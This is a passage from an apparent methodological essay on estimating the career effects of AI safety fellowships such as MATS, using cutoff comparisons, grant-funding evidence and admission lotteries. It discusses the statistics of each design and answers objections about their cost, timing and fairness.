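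An E-value is hard to interpret without a benchmark, which the recorded characteristics can provide. In the weighted comparison, earlier research experience was about four times as common among participants as among rejected applicants (70% against 17%), and rejected applicants who had it were 2.5 times as likely to enter the field as those without it. An unmeasured trait that was as unevenly distributed and as influential would explain all of the remaining 31 points. If the evaluator thinks that motivation matters as much as research experience and that selectors are as good at spotting it, the weighted comparison is not evidence of any effect. Comparing participants with the next-ranked applicants is safer, because people on either side of the cutoff are less likely to differ so much.

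*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) turns the threshold into a probability. The evaluator states how likely hidden traits of various strengths are, then calculates the chance that one is strong enough to explain the result. A funder and a programme director will probably start from different assumptions, but each would have to state them, and they could see whether the disagreement changes the answer. If a programme claims to speed up participants' careers, evaluators can use a related method from *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025), which applies to the time until an event such as a first job. It gives a separate threshold for each date, so a programme's lead at six months might withstand a hidden difference that could easily explain its lead at two years.

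## Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff

When a programme has 100 places, the applicant ranked 100th is probably much like the one ranked 101st, but only the 100th gets in. A cutoff comparison estimates the programme's effect by comparing people just either side of that line. Statisticians call it a regression discontinuity design, and Thomas-Walters recommended it for AI safety programmes in her 2026 audit. She argued that programmes already have applicants' scores and could look up their later careers online, without running a survey or changing how they admit people. Applicants supplied their data for another purpose, so a programme would need their consent or a documented legal basis for using it.

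### How the design works

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method in 1960 in a study of an American merit award. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) describes the award as an honorary certificate for students who scored above a threshold on a test. A comparison of winners with similar non-winners had suggested that public recognition made students keener on academic careers. Thistlethwaite and Campbell instead looked for a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold. They found one in students' chances of winning a scholarship, but no good evidence of one in their career plans. An evaluator who relied on the earlier comparison could have concluded that the certificate caused ambitions the students already had.

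The design needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment that depends on which side of the cutoff someone falls. Let $X$ be the score, $c$ the cutoff and $Y$ the outcome. The estimate is the jump in average outcomes at the cutoff:

$$\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x].$$

The first term is the average outcome of admitted applicants as their scores fall towards the cutoff, and the second is the average outcome of rejected applicants as their scores rise towards it. The jump equals the programme's effect at the cutoff if average outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score had nobody attended. This continuity assumption allows applicants with higher scores to have better prospects, as long as their prospects do not suddenly improve at the cutoff for some other reason. The assumption would fail if, for example, a second fellowship used the same score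 and cutoff.

In the worked example, comparing the participants with the next 100 applicants left 8 points of selection bias. If prospects decline steadily with rank and the programme helps everyone equally, 56% of applicants at the cutoff would enter without the programme and 76% with it. Comparing only the last ten admitted with the first ten rejected would then cut the bias to less than one point, but with so few people, chance could easily obscure the effect. To include more applicants, evaluators usually fit a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the two lines at that point.

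Another approach treats admission within a narrow band around the cutoff as if a lottery had decided it. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) sets out what this requires, including that the score has no bearing on applicants' prospects within the band. That assumption is stronger than continuity, but this approach may be the only practical choice when a programme has a handful of applicants near the cutoff.

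Evaluators can partly check whether applicants just above and just below the cutoff are comparable. If 40 applicants scored just above it and only 15 just below, an assessor may have rounded favourites up. Applicants can try to raise their own scores without invalidating the design, provided they cannot control their exact score. The two groups should also be similar on anything recorded before the decision, such as earlier publications. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) covers further checks, such as looking for jumps in outcomes at placebo cutoffs, where admission did not change, and repeating the analysis with wider and narrower score bands or without the applicants closest to the cutoff.

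### Cutoffs that only change the chance of a place

Some applicants above the cutoff decline their place, and some below it get in later from a waitlist. The jump in outcomes at the cutoff then understates the effect of attending, because scoring above the cutoff changes participation for only some applicants. The evaluator corrects for this by dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in the participation rate.

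Suppose that 90% of applicants just above the line attend, as do 20% of those just below it. If attending adds 20 points to a base of 56%, then 74% of the upper group and 60% of the lower group enter the field. The effect of attending is

$$\frac{\text{jump in outcomes}}{\text{jump in participation}} = \frac{74\% - 60\%}{90\% - 20\%} = \frac{14}{70} = 20 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The 14 points are the effect of a first-round offer. The 20 points apply only to people whose attendance depended on which side of the cutoff they fell, which excludes those who would have got in from the waitlist anyway. The calculation also assumes that crossing the cutoff affects careers only through attendance, which would be wrong if people who turned down an offer still impressed employers by mentioning it.

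Dividing by a small number makes the estimate very sensitive to random differences between the two groups. If crossing the cutoff raised the probability of attending by only 3 percentage points, a 20-point programme effect would produce a difference in outcomes of only 0.6 points. A random difference of 3 points would then produce an estimated effect of 100 points.

### The gate in MATS's selection process

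Outsiders can't tell whether a cutoff comparison would work for most programmes, because the programmes have published too little about how they select people. But MATS has published a great deal about its tenth cohort, which ran in summer 2026. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes three stages. An AI model screened out the weakest of about 2,200 applicants. AI models then graded the rest, and in the empirical research track MATS combined the grades into a composite score. About 600 applicants advanced on their scores to the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, and each mentor or group of mentors produced a ranked list. About 120 applicants received offers, and MATS put lower-ranked candidates on waitlists.

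Passing the composite-score cutoff only gets an applicant considered by mentors, so the cutoff is less suited to this comparison than it looks, even though the score is numerical and hundreds of people fall on each side. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the results for the empirical track, including those for people who reached mentors by special routes.

| Group | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
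|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reached mentor review | 791 | 147 (19%) |
| Lowest-scoring regular entrants | 14 | 0 |
| Rejected at the gate, with no special route | 892 | 0 |
| Let through for a top-10% coding test result | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Failed the gate, but trained by the mentor Neel Nanda | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Let through because an AI model recommended them to a mentor | 133 | 22 (17%) |

No mentor ranked any of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants, so barely clearing the gate seems to have done little for an applicant's chance of a place. Some people who failed the gate had much better odds because they could bypass it through Nanda's own selection process or another special route. A comparison of careers on either side of the gate would therefore involve two groups of people who mostly never attended MATS.

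The evidence about those 14 is weaker than it looks, however. Zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Their average composite score was also only 0.06, against 1.78 for the people rejected at the gate, so they cannot have narrowly cleared a strictly applied cutoff. Perhaps some of their scores were missing, or staff made exceptions. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of the applicants they reviewed, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. These figures contradict MATS's own conclusion that applicants in the bottom several tenths almost never get ranked. Special-route applicants with low scores may explain some of the pattern.

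Anyone with the raw records could check in an afternoon whether the cutoff is suitable for this comparison by plotting the share of applicants who got a place against their scores. If the share doesn't jump at the cutoff, an evaluator should not use it. Even if applicants just above the cutoff had a 10% chance of a place and those just below had none, a 20-percentage-point effect of getting a place would produce a difference of only 2 percentage points between the two groups' outcomes.

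### Combining mentors' lists

MATS has a separate admission cutoff for each mentor, between the offers and the waitlist on that mentor's list. Few applicants are near any one cutoff, but an evaluator can combine the lists by numbering applicants by their position relative to the cutoff. The last person offered a place on each list is +1 and the first person on the waitlist is −1, whatever their scores. The evaluator then compares these two people within each list and adds up the differences across lists. Comparing within lists avoids matching a sought-after mentor's near-miss applicants with a less popular mentor's fellows.

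For list $j$, let $Y_j^{+}$ and $Y_j^{-}$ be the outcomes of the people just above and just below the line, and let $D_j^{+}$ and $D_j^{-}$ record whether each of them attended. The combined estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_j (Y_j^{+} - Y_j^{-})}{\sum_j (D_j^{+} - D_j^{-})}.$$

Suppose there are 100 lists over several cohorts. Of the 100 people just above a cutoff, 90 attend MATS and 74 later enter the field. Of the 100 just below, 30 attend, because a place opened up or another mentor chose them, and 62 enter the field. The estimated effect of attending is the 12-point difference in field entry divided by the 60-point difference in attendance, or 20 percentage points. Even with 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 12-point difference would be about 13 points, so MATS would need to include more people from each list, more cohorts or other programmes. Thomas-Walters suggested pooling programmes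 for this reason, although the resulting average might not hold for any one of them.

The evaluator should use the cutoff as it stood when the first offers went out. If a mentor works down the waitlist until someone accepts, the applicant just above the final cutoff is always someone keen enough to accept. An estimate of MATS's effect based on that cutoff would therefore include the effect of that keenness.

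Discretion over where to set the cutoff is a bigger threat. A mentor who sees four excellent candidates and a sharp drop in quality after them may decide to take four. The fourth and fifth candidates are then next to each other on the list but differ greatly in quality. Some programmes admit everyone who meets a standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. This is harmless if they set the standard before reading the applications, but not if they adjust it to admit someone they like. In a ranked list, counting the people on each side of the cutoff cannot reveal such adjustments, because each rank has exactly one person. MATS could prevent the problem by having mentors say how many fellows they will take before they see the candidates. For past cohorts, an evaluator can only check whether the people just above the cutoff had better records when they applied than the people just below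 it.

Research funders have faced the same problem. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* examined US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fellowships, where staff can depart from reviewers' scores. It found that the scores predicted good science better than staff discretion did, and warned that regression discontinuity does not suit many funding processes.

### How noisy selection scores are

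The better selectors' rankings predict who will enter the field, the closer to the line an evaluator has to stay.

Selection scores for AI safety programmes seem to predict applicants' performance, but only weakly. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows in three cohorts, each with between 55 and 67 fellows in the analysis. In the tenth cohort, the composite score had almost no correlation (0.05) with results on a separate take-home test that 87 applicants took. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who turned out strongest had at first seemed below average.

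Other results favour the selectors. In a random pair of applicants, one ranked by a mentor and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant has the higher composite score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among applicants who got past the gate, the figure falls to 68%. Using the same kind of measure, MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports 72% to 78% for predicting which fellows went on to publish. MATS warns that these figures are probably too high, because it tested its predictions on the same small groups it used to make them.

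Scores also become less useful when all the applicants being compared are good. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) looked at 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top fifth and found that the scores were a poor guide to which of these projects would be most productive. This suggests that candidates near the cutoff at a highly selective programme are hard to tell apart, though reviewers may still be good at separating the top fifth from the rest.

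None of these studies measured whether applicants with higher scores are more likely to enter AI safety without the programme, which matters most for a cutoff comparison. Scores could be very poor predictors of research ability and still be highest for the most committed applicants. Programmes can test this relationship using rejected applicants alone. If those ranked just below the cutoff enter the field no more often than those ranked 50 places further down, the evaluator can reasonably compare a wider band of applicants.

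### Evidence from grants and a start-up accelerator

Like AI safety fellowships, NIH fellowships for recent doctoral graduates pay people to do research early in their careers. In 2011 the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren estimated that winning an NIH fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* looked at people who applied between 1996 and 2008 and estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of an R01, the main grant for independent researchers, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. These estimates call for some caution because NIH staff have a lot of discretion.

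A Dutch programme awarding €250,000 grants to recent PhDs had a much cleaner cutoff, because every winner had a higher score than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) pooled many of its competitions by counting ranks from each funding line, as an evaluator could do with mentors' lists, and compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

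| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere on the lists did not differ in this way, so it is unlikely that the winners were simply better. Yet winning did not increase publications or citations. The grant seems to have helped winners' careers in another way, perhaps by impressing later reviewers.

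The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Researchers who repeated the analysis on fourteen programmes from six funders in Europe and North America found that 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers won later funding. Among all applicants, the figures were 26% for winners and 15% for losers, so most of that 11-point gap seems to have been selection bias. But many of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate it.

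Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator for new companies, is closer to a fellowship in what it provides. Participants received about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used records of 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Scores did not fully determine who got a place, so the paper used the ratio of jumps described above. It found no evidence that the money and office space improved a company's fundraising, size or survival.

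About a fifth of participants in the later rounds also won places in an entrepreneurship school, which offered monthly meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, and introductions to prominent visitors. Among companies near the cutoff for the school, those that got in later raised $112,000 on average and employed 1.8 people, compared with $37,000 and 0.9 people for those that did not. The data included only 59 companies that went through the school, the cutoff was informal, and Leatherbee sat on the accelerator's advisory board. The accelerator also advertised the school's companies on its website, so investors may have responded to the publicity as well as to what the founders had learned.

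The study is a useful model for AI safety because it tested parts of a programme separately. MATS offers a stipend, an office, a mentor and a well-known name, and funders would like to know which of these matter. The economists also collected most of their outcome data from the web, for both participants and rejected applicants, as Thomas-Walters proposes to do.

### What rejection does to people

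Applicants just below the cutoff have been rejected. If rejection changes what they do next, their careers don't show what participants would have done had the programme never existed.

The Dutch grants suggest that rejection can discourage people. Narrow losers applied for the next grant far less often than narrow winners, and Bol and colleagues found that this was not because they had left academia or moved abroad. Of the narrow losers who did apply, 25% won (10 out of 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied (26 out of 59). If the narrow losers had applied as often as the narrow winners and still won 25% of the time, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won the next grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, the difference in application rates accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups.

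There is also evidence that rejection spurs people on. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run* reports that they used all 778,219 R01 grant applications from 1990 to 2005, and that the near-miss scientists were more likely to publish "hit" papers in the following five years. But a near miss also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10%.

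Those departures make the better performance hard to interpret. If the weaker scientists gave up after a rejection, the ones who remained would look stronger on average even if rejection had taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found an advantage. The researchers who studied the six funders also found that rejected scientists who reapplied had more highly cited work, but the advantage disappeared when they included everyone who was rejected. They suspect that rejected scientists with strong records are more likely to try again.

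Suppose that, of every 100 applicants near the cutoff, rejection deters 5 who would otherwise have entered AI safety. In the worked example, 51% of the near-miss applicants would then enter instead of 56%, and the programme would appear to add 25 percentage points when it adds 20. If rejection made people more determined, the comparison would understate the effect. Discouragement could be milder at MATS than in Dutch science, since about a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, but nobody knows how many others gave up.

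Evaluators can look for signs of discouragement by asking near-miss applicants where else they applied and when they stopped. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee looked for it among founders who had lost the competition for the entrepreneurship school, and their evidence suggested that discouragement did not explain their results. Programmes can also reduce the harm by telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest, so that good candidates do not conclude they have no chance.

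### Marginal entrants and the best fellows

A cutoff comparison estimates the effect on people who barely got in. Many organisers care more about the few participants from whom they expect most of the impact. No rejected applicant is comparable to those participants, so the comparison can't estimate the programme's effect on them. A programme could therefore be very valuable even if its effect at the cutoff is small.

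Thomas-Walters replies that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. This must be true to some extent for entry into the field, because if 90% of the best applicants would have entered anyway, the programme can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points.

But a small effect on the best fellows can matter more. Suppose that, in a group of fifteen, the programme raises the chance of entering the field by 10 points for the best three and by 30 points for the other twelve. On average, it then adds 0.3 top researchers and 3.6 others. If a top researcher is worth twenty of the others, the effect on the best three is worth 6 of the others, compared with 3.6 for the effect on the other twelve. A programme may also improve the work of people who would have entered anyway,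 and that benefit isn't limited by how likely they already were to enter. A brilliant fellow may learn more from a leading researcher than a weaker fellow would, or may not have needed a mentor. The reply is a reasonable guess about who gets jobs, but it doesn't show where most of a programme's value lies.

MATS's structure would allow an evaluator to partly test whether the estimated effect is larger or smaller for applicants with higher composite scores. With about 100 mentors and 120 places, many mentors probably make only one or two offers, so the applicant just above a mentor's cutoff may be that mentor's first choice. The cutoffs also fall at different levels of ability, because a popular mentor may reject applicants who would rank first with another. However, strong applicants rejected by one mentor will often get an offer from another, and for them the comparison would mostly measure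 the difference between two mentors.

For a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, the effect at the cutoff is the right figure, since the new fellows would come from just below it. It is a poor guide to whether the programme should exist at all, partly because it leaves out the best fellows. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that the design picks up effects that operate through which side of the cutoff people land on. A programme can also influence people before it decides on their applications. Someone who spends six months learning machine learning in the hope of getting into MATS gains those skills whether or not a mentor picks them. Applicants on both sides of the cutoff have done the same, so the comparison does not count those skills as an effect of MATS.

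## Ways to randomise admission and the objections to them

An evaluator who compares applicants on either side of a cutoff has to assume that the two groups had similar prospects. If a programme draws lots for some of its places, that assumption holds on average, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. A programme can also randomise when people start, which of two programmes they join, or who is invited to apply. These designs differ in how much control over admissions the programme gives up.

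### A lottery among everyone who passes the bar

In the simplest design, a lottery, the programme rejects applicants who fall below a minimum standard and draws names from the rest. The evaluator then compares all the winners, including those who turn down their place, with all the losers. The difference is the effect of the offer. Dividing it by the difference in attendance between the two groups gives the effect of attending, as in a cutoff comparison. According to *How to Randomize*, a lecture from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, a lottery can suit any programme with more eligible applicants than places and is easy to understand.

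Some research funders already draw at random from all proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among them. Many funders introduced lotteries so that reviewers would spend less time arguing over proposals of similar quality, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026). Evaluation is not usually their reason for using lotteries.

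The drawback of a lottery among all proposals that meet the standard is that a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. A fellowship that filled all its places this way would give its most impressive applicant the same chance as someone who barely met the standard.

### Admitting the best outright and drawing the remaining places

Owen and Varian (2018) study a compromise for allocating scholarships and customer rewards in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*. Everyone above an upper threshold gets the benefit, nobody below a lower threshold does, and recipients are chosen at random from those in between.

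Suppose a programme with 120 places ranks its applicants, admits the top 80 outright and fills the other 40 places by lottery from the next 80. The evaluator compares the 40 lottery winners with the 40 losers and leaves out the top 80. About 20 applicants ranked 81st to 120th, whom the programme would have admitted without a lottery, lose their places to applicants ranked 121st to 160th.

| How the programme fills 120 places | Top 80 who miss out | Ranks 81–120 who miss out | Margin of error on the effect |
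|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 0 | 0 | no lottery to analyse |
| Top 80 outright, 40 places drawn among the next 80 | 0 | 20 | ±21 points |
| All 120 places drawn among the top 160 | 20 | 10 | ±18 points |

The margins assume that 70% of winners and 50% of losers later work in AI safety. The full lottery is only slightly more precise, and the programme would lose a quarter of its 80 strongest applicants. Its one real advantage is that the organisers would also learn something about the programme's effect on those applicants. With either design, a single cohort gives a rough answer, so a programme would do better to repeat the draw or pool it with others.

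Owen and Varian work out the trade-off between precision and cost. In their basic model, half of the applicants get in and outcomes change in a straight line with the score. If chance decides for a fraction $\Delta$ of applicants in the middle, the design is

$$1 + 3\Delta^2(2 - \Delta^2)$$

times as efficient as a cutoff comparison, which would need that many times more applicants to be equally precise. A full lottery ($\Delta = 1$) is 4 times as efficient, and a lottery for the middle half is 2.3 times as efficient. The expected loss from admitting weaker people grows with $\Delta^2$, so the lottery for the middle half has 58% of the full lottery's precision at a quarter of its cost. The loss shrinks this quickly because a narrower band swaps fewer people, and those it swaps are closer in rank.

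Most fellowships admit far fewer than half of their applicants. Owen and Varian also consider a scheme that can admit only 15% of candidates. Admitting the top tenth outright and half of the next tenth by lottery is 1.62 times as efficient as a strict cutoff for estimating how the effect changes with the score. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that a programme with so few places can do better by using only two probabilities of admission, a low one for everyone below some score and a higher one for everyone above it. But a fellowship would then have to admit some low-scoring applicants, which few mentors would tolerate.

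The Graduate Applications International Network (GAIN), which mentors African students applying for graduate degrees in economics, has used a middle-band lottery (Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen, *Applying to International Opportunity*, 2026). GAIN admitted the most outstanding candidates directly and rejected those below its standard. Over two annual rounds, it drew lots among the 122 in between, admitting 66 and rejecting 56. Staff had already found choosing among these candidates difficult and quite subjective.

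GAIN held separate draws within groups defined by gender, by readiness for a doctorate or a master's degree, and by score on a practice entrance test. This made winners and losers similar on traits that probably affect the outcome. It also let GAIN keep its policy of favouring women, who had a 60% chance of winning in the first round, compared with 40% for men. When chances differ between groups, the evaluator compares winners with losers within each group and averages the differences. Otherwise, women would make up a larger share of winners than of losers, and any difference between men's and women's prospects would be mistaken for an effect of the programme.

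Shortly after the first draw, GAIN admitted two people who had lost. Adhar and colleagues rightly still counted them as losers, although this makes the programme look slightly less effective. A programme can avoid the temptation to admit losers by drawing a few extra winners at the start to allow for people who decline.

The edges of the band are still arbitrary. In the 120-place example, an applicant's chance drops from 50% at rank 160 to zero at rank 161. Using real peer-review scores, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing lotteries. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score. If it fell in equal steps from 100% at rank 81 to zero at rank 160, about 10 of the people ranked 81st to 120th would miss out instead of 20. But the estimate of the programme's effect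 would be less precise, because nearly everyone at the top of the band would win a place and nearly everyone at the bottom would lose.

### Delayed entry

A programme can also promise a place to everyone it selects and draw lots for when they start. For example, it could select 240 people at once and randomly assign 120 to start in January and 120 in July. The evaluator would compare the two groups just before July. Nobody loses a place, but the July group has to wait, and the programme cannot give the July places to people who apply in the meantime. The design therefore works best for a programme that is about to expand.

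*Random assignment*, a guide to trial design, points out two weaknesses of randomly delaying some participants' start. People who know they will get a place may behave differently while they wait. Someone with a fellowship starting in July may stop applying for jobs in February, which would make the January group look more successful by comparison. The evaluator can also measure only short-term outcomes, because after July both groups have taken part. Kidd says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme, so a six-month delay would miss most of them.

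### Random allocation between two programmes

One of Kidd's critics suggested assigning applicants at random to one programme or another and comparing their progress. The draw would include only applicants whom both programmes want to admit and who are willing to attend either. Everyone in the draw would get a place, so the main drawback is that the programmes would have to coordinate, though participants would also lose some choice.

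If programme A raises the share working in AI safety by 20 points and programme B by 15, the comparison shows a gap of 5 points. The gap would be the same if the effects were 5 and zero. A funder would learn which programme is better, but not whether either is worth paying for.

A programme could apply the same idea to one of its components. About 75% of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. If MATS drew lots among fellows with borderline extension applications, it could find out what the extra months add without changing who gets into the programme.

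### Random encouragement to apply

An organiser can randomise invitations instead of admission. For example, a random half of a mailing list gets a personal message about a course, and anyone can still sign up. *Random assignment* recommends this for programmes that are open to everyone eligible but used by only some. BlueDot's free online courses come closest to that description.

Suppose an organiser invites 5,000 of 10,000 people at random. Of those invited, 8% take the course, compared with 3% of the others. Two years later, 4% of the invited group and 3% of the others work in AI safety. The estimated effect of taking the course is the 1-point difference in careers divided by the 5-point difference in attendance, or 20 percentage points. Even with 10,000 people, the margin of error is about 14 points. The estimate applies only to people who took the course because they were invited, and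 it assumes that the invitation affected careers only by getting people onto the course.

Randomly inviting people to apply costs the programme almost nothing, but it would change too few admissions to be useful for a selective fellowship. At MATS's offer rate of 5.7%, if invitations persuaded ten more people in every hundred to apply, and they were as good as the usual applicants, there would be about 0.6 extra offers per hundred people invited.

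### Drawing among applicants a mentor has already approved

The 120-place example assumed a single ranking of applicants, which MATS doesn't have because its mentors choose their own fellows. MATS found that mentors who study the inner workings of AI models put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling and overseeing models put more on software engineering and soft skills. An applicant near the top of one mentor's list may not appear on another's.

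Kidd also objected that MATS's main client is mentors, not fellows. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, the best ones want to work only with the best people, and strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS can't make mentors take someone they don't want, and would lose their goodwill if it tried.

A lottery does not have to assign anyone to an unwilling mentor. Suppose a mentor has two places and considers five applicants acceptable. The mentor gives the first place to a favourite, and a draw among the other four fills the second. The evaluator compares the winner's outcomes with those of the three who lost the draw, does the same for every other mentor, and averages the differences.

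MATS already has applicants for such a draw. In summer 2026, its mentors ranked 189 applicants. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on waitlists. If each of about 100 mentors had kept a first choice, roughly 26 places would have remained for the other 89 ranked applicants. Comparing 26 winners with 63 losers is about as precise as comparing two groups of 40. In practice the draw would be somewhat smaller, because some mentors rank only one person and applicants can win a place only with a mentor who ranked them.

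An applicant on three mentors' lists has more chances to win a place than someone on one list, and is probably stronger too. MATS could account for this by simulating the draw thousands of times with the same lists to estimate each person's overall chance of a place. The evaluator would then compare winners and losers who had the same chance.

Mentors could still defeat the design by listing only the people they most want. Before mentors see any applications, MATS could fix the number of places to be filled by lottery. It could also invite mentors to volunteer instead of requiring all of them to take part. The result would then apply only to fellows whose mentors volunteered, but that is better than no result.

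### What weaker fellows would cost

Kidd's strongest worry is that even slightly weaker fellows could do a lot of harm by wasting the time of the mentors whose work matters most. He thinks the field is in something like wartime and that every cohort counts.

How much a programme loses by using a lottery depends on how well selectors can distinguish between applicants near the cutoff. The MATS data on selection scores suggest they may not be able to do this well. MATS also reports that, in three cohorts, results on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS partly centralised its selection during that time. Neither result is decisive, because mentors never rate the applicants they reject and may judge fellows against the rest of the cohort.

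Rankings are probably more informative at the extremes. One person who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, could not recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth who went on to perform in the top tenth, but expected little difference between the 15th applicant and the 16th. This is a good reason to admit the best applicants outright and draw lots only among those near the admission cutoff. A programme could also exempt the mentors whose time is most valuable from the lottery.

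The cost in the 120-place example is the number of places that change hands, multiplied by the average difference in what those places achieve:

$$\text{cost} = 20 \times (\text{value of a place for ranks 81–120} - \text{value for ranks 121–160}).$$

Suppose a funder values each additional person working in AI safety at $400,000 and expects a place to raise someone's chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points. A place is then worth $60,000. If places for the lower-ranked group are worth 10% less, each swap loses $6,000 and the lottery costs $120,000, or about 1.7% of the whole cohort's value. If they are worth 30% less, the lottery costs $360,000, or 5%. The value of a place should also include the research that a fellow and mentor do together, which could widen the gap between the two groups.

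The lottery might even increase the programme's total effect, if lower-ranked applicants gain more from a fellowship than the higher-ranked applicants they replace. Owen and Varian give the similar example of free tutoring that the strongest students don't need.

### Whether the results would come too late

Kidd expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within a few years. On that timeline, results that arrive 18 months after a cohort ends may be too late to use.

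However, a programme meant to speed up entry into a field should show some results early. Kidd says that MATS's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. If MATS succeeds, more winners than losers should be working in the field six months after the programme. A critic with a background in global health thought measuring acceleration would take three to five years of follow-up. It might take that long to see whether the losers catch up, but a funder could act on the early gap without waiting.

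Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could judge fellows' research at the end of the programme. If places were assigned by lottery, the panel would also need work from the applicants who lost, who would have no fellowship project to submit. The programme could pay both groups to complete the same short research task and not tell the judges which applicants had attended.

Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to study past applicants, which requires no lottery and makes no cohort worse. She is right that programmes should do this first. At MATS, though, such a study would have to rely on the mentors' old lists and could not rule out that mentors set their cutoffs where quality dropped.

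The argument from urgency is also an old one. In *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, Sempere (2018) assessed a possible trial of a selective summer camp on rationality and warned that funders who accept weak evidence now, instead of better evidence two or three years later, give programmes a reason not to collect the better evidence. With 20 to 30 students a year, the trial would have taken several years to show much. A programme that had started a yearly draw in 2018 would still have had its answer well before now.

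### Whether it is fair to turn away the best applicants

The global health critic who urged MATS to try a lottery conceded that it would be harsh on the best applicants, at what may be a critical point in their careers. Sempere says the Center for Applied Rationality, the organisation behind the summer camp, had a related objection. It was reluctant to find people who wanted to come and then forbid them to.

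An oversubscribed programme already turns people away, and in the 120-place example a lottery doesn't change how many. It gives everyone ranked 81st to 160th an even chance of a place, whereas a strict ranking would admit the first 40 of them and reject the other 40. The lottery band should be narrow enough that the selectors can't tell these two groups apart, in which case they have no good reason to favour the higher-ranked group.

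Another commenter argued that a lottery could feel less unfair than a ranking if the programme announces the rules in advance and admits how unsure it is about the order of applicants. Research funders' experience is encouraging. The Swiss National Science Foundation tells applicants that it may draw lots near the funding line, and *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) reports that the foundation had received no reactions from them, good or bad. In New Zealand, most applicants to one grant scheme agreed with random selection. But rejection from a talent programme may hurt more than losing a grant, because the programme can look like the only way into a career.

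A programme also has to decide what to tell applicants about the draw. GAIN told losers that they had qualified but lost a draw, encouraged them to keep applying, and sent them links to other mentoring programmes. It didn't tell winners that chance had played a part, in case they took it as a sign that they were weaker than the rest. The commenter who favoured announcing the rules also suggested giving losers a certificate saying they had been good enough. This would be kind, but it would also change what the lottery measures. If employers valued the certificate as much as a place on the programme, any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from the mentoring, research and contacts, not the programme's name.

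### What decisions the answer could change

Kidd doubted that a trial would be very useful. It might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants or mass communication, but he pointed out that most of these already have as much money as they can use. Another commenter asserted that the programmes work and that the money would do more good if a talented manager spent it improving some short-term measure. But a manager could raise placement rates, for example, just by admitting people who were already on their way into the field.

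A lottery near the line, like a cutoff comparison, is most directly useful for deciding whether to add places. Suppose a funder will decide in two years whether to pay for 40 more places a year for three years. MATS gave each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and a research manager, so assume a place costs $50,000 in all. The expansion would then cost $6 million.

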